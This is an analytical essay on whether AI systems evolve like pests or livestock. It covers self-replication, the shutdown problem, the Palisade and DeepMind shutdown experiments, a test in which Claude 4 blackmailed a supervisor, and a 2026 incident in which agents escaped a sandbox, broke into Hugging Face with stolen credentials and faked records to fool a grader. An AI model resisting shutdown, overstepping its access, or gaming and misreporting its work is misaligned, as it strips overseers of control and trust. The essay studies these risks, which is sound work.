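AI systems might also take over the breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would plan its own improvement, so its evolution still wouldn't be blind. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes selection among existing variants from "agent-directed evolution", in which agents control where to search for improvements. But a planned process could still be bad for people, because the system could choose successors that people couldn't control. Boudry and Friederich accept that such scenarios deserve to be taken seriously.

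### Drexler's version of the argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, independently reached similar conclusions. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that people wrongly imagine AI as a creature and should instead think of it as a pool of abilities to combine and direct. An animal's body and behaviour evolved because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it does better at tasks such as predicting text or following instructions, and the model's own survival isn't normally one of those tasks.

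Training also uses information that is lost in natural selection. An animal that dies young contributes nothing further to evolution, but the training process can use a partly trained model's poor performance to adjust its weights and improve the next version directly.

Drexler concludes that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Breeding animals for traits that people want often makes them less able to live without human care. Dairy cows produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but they need people to manage them. An AI system selected for usefulness may likewise be unable to maintain itself. That depends on the work it is selected to do, because a company may want an agent that can keep its own servers running.

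Drexler worries most that people will succeed in breeding AI systems that please them. Companies selected social media algorithms for holding people's attention, and they contributed to addiction and political division while doing what their owners wanted. Drexler fears that more capable systems could weaken people's judgment in the same way. He also notes that language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of ambition and self-preservation. A model could therefore imitate a drive to survive without having evolved one, though he thinks developers could correct such a habit more easily than a basic drive.

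### Who breeds the Darwin Gödel Machine?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, makes the dispute more concrete. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one and has a language model write a new version of it. It then tests the new version, which can become a parent itself if it does well enough.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the machine as an example of AI development "edging closer" to their ecosystem scenario. The search improves the agents' ability to write code, including the code for better agents, so progress in one round can speed up the next.

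Boudry disagrees because people chose the two tests whose scores largely determine which agents have descendants. SWE-bench requires agents to fix software bugs, and Polyglot is a set of programming challenges. None of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment. Boudry borrows a comparison from the AI model Claude, in which the machine is like a corn breeder, while Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, is like a dish of gut bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

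Boudry is right on the two questions that define the scenarios, so the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs in the breeder scenario. The researchers set the benchmarks and decided how the system would use the scores to choose what to copy. A program carries out the selection, but the researchers are still the breeders, just as a farmer would be if he used a machine to sort seeds by size.

It does show that people can hand over much of the work and still be breeders, since the machine already produces the variants and applies the tests. Agents that score higher on a coding test still don't have permission to rewrite the tests or start copies outside the experiment, but they might be better at finding a way to do so.

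### The exchange in PNAS

In their April 2026 PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised Boudry and Friederich's case. Boudry answered in an essay and in a shorter letter to the journal. The three replied in July, and Boudry continued the argument on his blog.

One objection is that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can download, alter and copy an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its weights. Users, hobbyists and rival companies influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

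Boudry replies that breeding still counts as domestication when thousands of people do it without a central plan, as they did with medieval crops and dogs. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so the species is less likely to end up as a single selfish type.

He is right that having many breeders is different from having none. But variety is less reassuring if a single escape could do serious harm. Suppose 1,000 groups each modify a model, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an agent that spreads out of control. The chance that at least one group does so is about 63%, however much the models differ from one another. Once the agent is spreading, its maker may not be able to recall it.

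Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company might select for docility, but a platform that uses the model could favour versions that hold users' attention or get past content filters. Criminals could select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts that this would cause harm but says people would still be doing the breeding, just as tobacco companies deliberately made cigarettes addictive.

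The three authors also ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect. Boudry compares this to saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. Human taste already explains the breeding, and calling the genes selfish adds nothing to that explanation.

Boudry's answer makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't remove the danger. If someone breeds agents to get past filters, the agents will get better at it, whatever we call the process. That ability could help them spread if their breeder lost control. This fits Boudry and Friederich's own point that domesticated doesn't mean safe.

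The disagreement over intelligence is harder to settle. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding AI for intelligence differs from breeding cows for milk because it could erode human control. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best human players but are no harder to control.

Chess programs show that a system can become much better at a difficult mental task without wanting to escape. But skill at chess can't help a program get out of its computer, whereas a coding agent is skilled with software, including the software that confines it. The comparison therefore leaves out the feature that worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They still need to show that agents would use this skill to escape, and Boudry thinks agents would want to only if they were deliberately programmed to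 or went through thousands of generations of blind selection.

In July, Müller and colleagues returned to their argument that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, which could hide rare but catastrophic failures. They added that usefulness and controllability conflict, which makes the problem worse. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), replies that breeders worked like this for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing anything about genes. He agrees that the method is "not without risk".

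Breeders have run into that risk too. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. But farmers could stop planting a bad variety, and a badly bred dog can only be in one place at a time. A company might run the same AI model in millions of conversations before anyone finds a rare flaw, and every copy would have it. Breeders' experience shows that selection by appearance can work, though mostly where people could survive and correct their mistakes.

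The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see existing models' deceptive behaviour as a warning, while Boudry thinks the models are imitating human writing.

### What "Wuhan moment" was supposed to mean

In the April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry took this as a comparison between AI systems and the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. He objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved for hundreds of millions of years to infect animals and spread between them. AI systems have always been under human control, so nothing similar has prepared them to spread.

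Müller and colleagues reply that he misread them. They agree that the virus evolved in the wild. They say the similarity is that, before the pandemic, people knew every conceivable way new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and stricter regulation could have limited the risk.

Boudry finds this puzzling too. He doubts that most virologists would say they knew every route in advance, and points out that many experts thought influenza was the most likely cause of the next pandemic. Nobody could have listed the mutations that made the actual pandemic virus so successful. He thinks a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have lowered the risk.

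The phrase fails as a comparison between AI and a virus, for the reason Boudry gives, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't defend that reading. It is reasonable as a comparison between two failures to act on a known danger if they drop the claim about "all conceivable routes". Another coronavirus had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004, so people had some warning even though they couldn't predict the details. Lowering a risk without eliminating it can also be worthwhile. But this version gives no indication of how close AI is to a disaster, which is what Boudry disputed.

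Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They say this copying could make the ecosystem scenario possible, although it did not result from evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which Boudry considers a poor guide.

### What both sides accept

Both sides think AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous and that people should prevent it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of truly Darwinian competition could produce AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or deliberate release.

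He also accepts that such systems would be hard to eradicate, because attempts to remove them would select for the ones that survive, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The remaining disagreement is about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be.

Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner. He considers computer viruses the closest existing counterpart to feral AI. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always adapted before every computer was infected. He expects people to use obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones in the same way. He thinks feral AI could threaten human survival only if it improved itself too quickly for defenders to respond, which he considers very unlikely.

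### Whether parasites spare their hosts

Boudry supports this expectation with the biological claim that parasites "almost never kill off their host populations". This is often true because a parasite spreads only if its reproduction number, R, is above 1. R is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before it is removed. For a disease, each infection counts as a copy. Suppose R is 4 in a population of 1,000 frogs and falls in proportion to the number of frogs. Once fewer than 250 frogs are left, R is below 1, so the disease will probably die out before the frogs do.

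The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* shows how this protection can fail. It infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, and can stop their hearts by upsetting the balance of salts in their blood. Biologists link it to the probable extinction of dozens of species. It can infect hundreds of species, and some, such as the American bullfrog, often carry it without becoming seriously ill. These carriers keep the fungus spreading even when a more vulnerable species has almost disappeared, so R may not fall below 1 in time to save that species.

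Most parasites don't cause extinctions, but Boudry's "almost never" allows for exceptions. The exceptions matter here because a parasite's dependence on its host limits the damage only if the parasite has nowhere else to live. Feral AI would live on computers, so people wouldn't be its hosts in the biological sense. Killing people would eventually stop it from spreading if it needed them to keep the power on, but not if machines could do that work.

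Boudry also says that viruses often become less lethal over time. But in a note to his earlier essay, he points out that natural selection ultimately favours viruses that spread, regardless of how much harm they do. A virus becomes milder if killing its host too soon prevents it from infecting others. An AI program that harmed people without slowing its own spread would face no such pressure to become less harmful. A disease can also be a catastrophe without wiping out humanity, as smallpox was.

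Another exception in his essay is that prehistoric humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He attributes the extinctions to humans' greater intelligence and argues that feral AI would have to compete with AI systems on our side. His reassurance therefore depends less on how parasites behave and more on whether those systems would be capable and loyal enough.

### AI as part of a human lineage

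The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey compares AI with the free-living bacterium that gave rise to mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells. After the bacterium entered another cell, the two lineages, which had reproduced separately, became one new kind of individual. Mitochondria now reproduce inside our cells and pass from mother to child.

Rainey thinks something similar could happen to people and AI. According to his *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), people and their AI devices would have to keep changing in response to each other in ways that affected how well they did. Parents would also have to pass on the contents of their devices to their children. For example, an assistant might spend decades learning how a family manages its health and money, and each child might receive a copy. If families with better assistants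 had more surviving children, selection would act on the combination of person and assistant. Rainey and Hochberg develop the same idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025).

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes three routes this relationship could take. AI could remain a shared system that does not reproduce, like today's language models, but changes the conditions in which people live and evolve. It could form its own reproducing lineages, which then enter partnerships with people. Or children could inherit AI as part of their development. Only the last two routes could produce a joint human and AI lineage that selection could act on.

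When a lineage produces something new, the two don't always join. Rainey also discusses cancers that spread between animals, such as one in dogs and another in Tasmanian devils. These began as an animal's own cells, escaped its control and became lineages that live at the expense of other animals. The outcome depends on whether the two sides reproduce together. Mitochondria generally depend on the survival and reproduction of the animal they live in, while a contagious cancer can move to another animal before its host dies.

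In Rainey's comparison, unlike the livestock one, the breeder might change as well. He warns that people could miss such a transition because AI would still look like an ordinary tool. But this evolution would be slow, because selection on the joint lineage of humans and AI would have to work through differences in how many children people had, and ten human generations take about 250 years. Companies could replace their AI models hundreds of times in that period, and each replacement could break the inheritance that Rainey's argument requires.

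## The view that machines have no goals of their own because they are not alive

Some philosophers and scientists think that only living things have goals of their own, and that a machine without goals has no reason to turn against anyone. A dog gets some of its drives from breeders, but most come from wolves, which had to find food, avoid injury and compete for mates. In their view, AI systems have no such drives, so even the comparison with livestock makes them seem more like animals than they are.

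### What an organism has at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that purposes begin with metabolism. A bacterium stays alive only as long as it keeps replacing the material in its body. Jonas concluded that food and poison are good or bad for the bacterium itself, because it can die, whereas nothing is good or bad for a stone, which lasts without doing anything.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more exact with the concept of autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system continually produces its own components, and those components keep the production going. In a cell, metabolism makes fats and proteins. The fats form a membrane that holds in the chemicals metabolism needs, and some of the proteins let food in and waste out. If one of these processes stops for long, the others fail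 too. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own buildings and machines.

The biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this to AI in roughly four steps:

1. An organism has to keep making itself or die, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it.
2. To stay alive, it also has to act in ways that suit its surroundings. A bacterium swims towards food and can tell it from poison, without thinking about either.
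3. A program doesn't make itself. People supply its instructions, its data, the computer it runs on and the measure of its success.
4. A program's goals therefore always come from outside, and it acts on behalf of a person or an organisation or not at all.

A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, though few people think it has goals. It isn't a counterexample, because it can't go looking for more wax and so the second step excludes it.

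Jaeger accepts that programs can select their own tasks from a range and outdo people at some of them. He thinks they differ from organisms in how they are organised. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, but a bacterium's genetic instructions and its chemistry work only as a unit. He also says that organisms live in a "large world", where they must work out what their problems are, while a program is given problems that someone has already defined. He therefore prefers the term "algorithmic mimicry" to "artificial intelligence" and predicts that if anyone ever creates a general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

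Jaeger's point about ready-made problems has held up least well, because AI agents now work for days on tasks in which they have to discover the obstacles themselves. Jaeger could reply that they are still pursuing a goal that people set. That reply leaves him with a claim about where a program's goals ultimately come from, which is compatible with the program working out many steps of its own.

### Drives that come from evolution

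The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 essay without relying on metabolism. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among social primates, intelligence helped an individual gain rank and leave more offspring. Zador and LeCun compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win a fight but don't make it want to fight. AI systems never had to compete for food or mates, so they saw no reason why greater intelligence would make these systems want power.

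If AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human control, they would acquire the history that Zador and LeCun say they lack, and that argument would no longer apply to them. Jaeger's argument still would, because they would still be programs running on hardware they hadn't made.

Boudry agrees with Zador and LeCun, and blames part of the confusion on two senses of the word "goal". An evolved creature's goals are drives that persist from one situation to another and belong to a coherent self with a deep urge to survive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context. A fox gets hungry wherever it is, but a chess program tries to win only when someone has started a game. Boudry thinks most stories about AI taking over the world start with a program that has narrow targets and then assume it has the drives of an evolved creature.

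He also doubts that there is always a single system that could have the drives. Following Drexler, he points out that a commercial AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop.

Given these arguments, it is fair to expect anyone who fears AI to explain what would lead a system to do harm, not just to say that it will be very intelligent.

### A virus has no goals either

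One answer is that harm doesn't require goals. A virus doesn't make its own parts, so by Jaeger's standard it has even less claim to goals than a bacterium, yet viruses kill people. Even if AI has no goals because it is not alive, it doesn't follow that AI is harmless. Boudry recognizes this, writing that a virus may not "want" to kill you but can still wreak havoc.

Software has done damage without wanting anything and without a history of natural selection. Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no such history, and they could point out that a virus owes its harmful traits to one, even though it wants nothing. But the program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988 had no such history either, and it spread from computer to computer across the early internet. Morris said he had not meant to cause harm, but the program infected the same machines again and again until they slowed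 to a crawl. By a common estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those then connected.

The virus comparison shows that something can cause harm without clearly being alive. But a virus does its harm by copying itself inside people's cells, and a given AI system may have no equivalent mechanism.

The comparison is also reassuring in one respect, because a virus can't change its approach when people start washing their hands unless a mutation happens to help. People have beaten several diseases by finding and removing one thing the microbe depended on. An opponent that could notice this and look for an alternative would be much harder to beat.

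### What planning adds

Another answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to stay running. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential case for it in 2008. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. On this view, an assigned goal of the kind Boudry describes is enough to give a system a reason to stay running, provided it can plan.

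Russell put the point to LeCun and Zador in an online debate in 2019 by describing a simple decision problem. Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee, there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off on the way, and it can disable its off switch. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will therefore disable the switch, and would do so even if the risk of being switched off were one in a million.

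LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. The example can be extended to include one. Let *g* be the chance of shutdown if the robot does nothing and *f* the smaller chance if it interferes. Let *V* be the value it places on the task and *c* the penalty it assigns to interfering. It interferes when

*V*(*g* − *f*) > *c*

With *V* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *f* = 0, the robot leaves the switch alone as long as the risk of shutdown is no more than 20%, so it does so at 5%. If the task is ten times as valuable, the threshold falls to 2%, and the robot disables the switch at the same 5% risk. LeCun is right that a safeguard can change the outcome, but a penalty large enough for a small errand may be too small for an important one, when people would most want to be able to stop the machine.

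The usual argument is that AI systems will probably avoid shutdown because staying on would help with many goals. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies two gaps in this argument. First, a system may have several goals, and some, such as respect for people's wishes, could outweigh the benefit of staying on. Second, the argument supports fears of human extinction only if a system would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so this requires a stronger assumption about what the system values.

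Some philosophers have tried to close the gaps with mathematical proofs. Elliott Thornley imagined an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent it from being pressed, or leave it alone. He assumed that the agent's preferences are consistent in certain standard ways, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. He proved that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed to what it expects if the button is pressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed.

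Thorstad agrees that this follows but compares such an agent with his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, yet drops it when he asks. The dog's preferences can depend on whether he has made a request. An AI system with preferences of this kind could work hard at a task and still stop when told. It is unclear whether developers can train such preferences reliably, and Thorstad warns that the technical solutions proposed so far would make models perform considerably worse.

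If instrumental convergence is even partly right, comparisons with microbes understate the risk. Bacteria cannot anticipate a treatment, whereas a planning system can foresee an obstacle and try several ways around it without any of its copies being destroyed first.

Boudry's two senses of "goal" suggest an answer. A program's target is tied to one task, so any reason to stay running disappears when the task ends. This limits the danger, but Russell's robot doesn't need a lasting self to protect itself for the length of an errand. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that agents can carry out increasingly long tasks. For a system working for a month, shutdown would be an obstacle throughout that month.

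### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, tested whether existing models would interfere with their own shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems and to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

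The researchers had told those models to finish the problems but had not told them to accept shutdown. When they did, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

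Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team's measure was stricter, because the model counted as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately, without looking around first. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
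|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, plus an instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and compliance means requesting the next problem | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it after someone wipes it | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

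The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. When Gemini didn't comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the maths or at least save its progress. DeepMind concluded that the conflict came from ambiguous instructions and that the experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive. DeepMind also tested Palisade's clarified instructions, which worked less well than DeepMind's own. This helps to explain why the two groups got different results.

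The result in the fourth row is the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because a system that valued its own existence should care most when someone is about to wipe it. The last row closely matches the coffee robot example, since staying on was useful to the model only until the answers were in, and after that it let itself be shut off.

Commenters on Google DeepMind's article disagreed about this. One said the model had recognised that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and called this instrumental convergence. The commenter accepted that a clear instruction could still outweigh it, but doubted that developers could write one for every unwanted shortcut. Another replied that reasoning about one maths task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the results gave no evidence of the latter. Both can be right, because Omohundro's argument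 requires only the narrow kind of reasoning, repeated in one task after another.

The experiments are less informative about serious harm. Thorstad notes that no one would have suffered if a model had carried on with its maths problems, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown that remained after Palisade made its instructions clearer. An Anthropic experiment, also from 2025, is closer to the cases that worry people. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

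A perfect score in 1,000 runs also does not rule out occasional resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. In 33% of Gemini's failures without advance warning, and 89% of those with it, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. A more informative experiment would train a goal into a model, instead of writing it in the instructions, and then test whether the model still complied with a request to shut down.

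### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents caused real damage while pursuing a task. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

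OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and intended each to work alone. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

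On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a shared software store. Other agents found the request and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper about the test, concluded that an automated grader would check how they got their answers, and begun looking for a way to fool it. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet, and the next day the agents got into the company's systems to learn more about the grader. About 700 took part. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they got their answers.

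The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the break-in was outside their task. One agent declined to join for that reason. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

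Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

### Three readings of the incident

People soon disagreed about what kind of behaviour this was. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) centres the dispute on anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to things that aren't human. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two extreme views of the behaviour, as an early machine civilisation or as an ordinary security failure.

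A reader who commented on Boudry's essay saw "functional self-preservation" in the incident, meaning that the agents stole credentials and avoided detection to protect their own operation, without having to feel anything. The agents did get around security checks, but mostly when a check blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' work. Staying in operation was not among the seven motives it listed.

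Some agents ran experiments that could crash their own machines or ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others. One agent agreed to end its run early although it had a very large computing budget left. Another hesitated over a similar sacrifice, and a third pressed it to keep its promise because the information would save hundreds of others. These cases are strong evidence against self-preservation, if that means keeping one instance running.

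The agents look more like an ant colony, in which workers give up their own interests for the nest. OpenAI uses the words "ecosystem" and "swarm", and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel divides the story into three successive "civilizations". The agents shared out the work, appointed coordinators and left notes for their successors. They also invented rules for pausing risky actions, although some agents ignored them.

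The July agents did behave like ants, but the causes may differ. Ants help their colony because, over many generations, colonies with helpful workers left more descendants. The agents had no such history. Hamilton's rule doesn't explain their behaviour, even though identical copies have a relatedness of 1, because the rule explains what selection favours over generations and these agents weren't leaving offspring. Many of the agents that volunteered to make sacrifices also had little to lose, since they had almost used up their budgets or believed that the grader would fail them whatever they did.

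In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra gives a simpler explanation, that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI's findings partly support him. The company trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised messages grew out of this training. Attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the environment became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced them. Some of the agents had also trained in May and June, when an earlier message board was available, according to OpenAI's technical report.

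"Exactly" is too strong, because the test instructions allowed only one method of solving each task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Training rewarded cheating and teamwork in some situations, and the agents then did both in a new one. The evidence for this comes mainly from OpenAI, since the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in systems from several developers suggests more than a quirk of one company's training. That is a good reason to look for a common cause, but the cause could still be training, since the large companies use similar methods.

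Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for poor engineering. Her criticism doesn't depend on whether AI systems have goals of their own. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open is responsible for what happens, whatever the tiger's reason for leaving.

Since all three readings can explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, other observations would have to separate them:

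| Observation | Self-preservation predicts | A colony predicts | Trained habits predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone switches off an agent after its task is finished and graded | It resists | It resists only if other agents still need it | It doesn't resist |
| An agent that could pass its own task gets a request to give up its run | It refuses | It agrees if others gain more, especially copies of the same model | It agrees if the request resembles the teamwork that training rewarded |
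| Developers train the model again without rewarding cheating or teamwork | Little changes | Little changes | Both become much rarer |

The last experiment could also have a fourth result, in which cheating and teamwork disappear after the new training but return when agents face longer or harder tasks. That would suggest the agents were working out afresh that breaking rules and recruiting help are useful, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument. In that case, developers couldn't solve the problem just by removing the rewards that had encouraged it. Outsiders can't easily run these experiments on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has quarantined its weights.

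For now, trained habits combined with planning fit the evidence best. Some doubt remains because the investigation stopped at 13 July, and in the following week agents broke into part of OpenAI's own systems.

### Whether AI deception is real deception

Boudry thinks that AI systems only appear to deceive, and he compares their lies to a chatbot's declaration of love. In biology, he says, deception means sending false information that helps the sender survive or reproduce, and it doesn't require thought. A moth with misleading wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but the genes for those markings spread because predators are fooled by them. By contrast, the future of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it.

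About 7% of the July agents' transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained faked records of what an agent had done. The faked records were small tests of a method for misleading the grader, and at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their records. A few also sent malicious material to Hugging Face with harmless-looking descriptions.

Boudry is right that this did nothing for the agents' survival or reproduction, but training provides a feedback loop like the moth's. If misleading a grader earns a reward, training strengthens the tendency to mislead graders, just as fooling predators makes the moth's genes more common. The loop changes a model's tendencies rather than the number of its copies. It usually stops when training ends, but the tendencies remain.

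Deception doesn't have to benefit the deceiver. An accountant who falsifies the books for her employer, and gains nothing herself, has still deceived the auditor. An AI agent that fakes a record so that the grader will accept its answer is doing something similar in pursuit of a goal it was assigned.

Whose interest the deception serves does affect what else to expect. A system protecting itself would have reason to hide from anyone who could switch it off. One pursuing a score would mainly hide from whatever awarded the score, and might stop if failing honestly carried no penalty. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often tried to mislead automated checks and very rarely wrote about hiding from people, which fits the pursuit of a score. They are cautious about this finding because they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search most of the transcripts,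 and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

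## The view that comparisons with biology are poor evidence about AI

Some researchers think that comparing AI with a virus or a dog tells people less than studying AI would, and often misleads them. They distrust this method whether it leads people to expect AI systems to behave like pests or like livestock.

### Manheim's case against the biorisk analogy

David Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, compares the risks of AI with those of epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons, and finds the differences more compelling than the similarities. The main difference is that a pathogen has to attack a body, while AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts, politics or the economy. Human bodies change very little, have evolved defences and are the subject of a huge research effort. Few of the other systems are known to be robust, and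 they can fail in many ways.

Readers objected that pathogens also attack crops and wildlife, and that immunologists would not call their own field well understood. Manheim replied that other hosts are also fairly fixed targets, and that researchers can at least test a vaccine in the laboratory and then in trials. He said that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. That claim is too strong, since developers do test models before release, but they have no test as dependable as a clinical trial.

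Most of Manheim's other differences concern what people have done about the two risks, and some of those have changed since he wrote.

| Pathogens | AI, according to Manheim in 2024 | What differs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They attack bodies | It could attack almost any system people depend on | The hazard | The same |
| Following safety rules protects the researchers themselves | Many researchers oppose safeguards | Partly the hazard, because a careless AI researcher doesn't catch anything | The hazard is the same |
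| A treaty bans biological weapons | No treaty bans dangerous AI | Institutions | The same |
| Known authorities receive mandatory disease reports | Nobody knows what to report, and no authority receives reports | Institutions | The EU and California have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents |
| Laboratories have safety standards | Developers of risky new systems have none | Institutions | The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks |

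The differences between institutions don't show that AI behaves unlike a pathogen. Smallpox was much the same disease in 1950 as in 1700, when there was no international system for reporting it. Without the right institutions, there may be nobody to carry out a method borrowed from disease control, but that could also be a reason to create those institutions. Manheim also makes the governance of biological risks look more orderly than it is. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret weapons programme into the early 1990s.

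The differences between the hazards will last longer, but they don't make AI look safer. AI could be worse than disease if it has more targets and people defend them less well. Manheim's argument is therefore more a reason to avoid copying public health methods than a reason to worry less. He accepts that similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields, once people understand the limits of the comparison.

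### Comparisons chosen to fit a conclusion

In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the broader complaint that people treat comparisons as arguments, although they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work. He listed ten that well-known writers had used, from a superior alien species to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. He argued that a vivid comparison gives the impression that somebody has a detailed model of AI when nobody does.

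Barnett also thinks writers choose comparisons for the feeling they produce. Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, once compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a carefully raised animal can turn on its keeper, but he sees no reason to think it is a better guide than the retriever to how AI is likely to behave.

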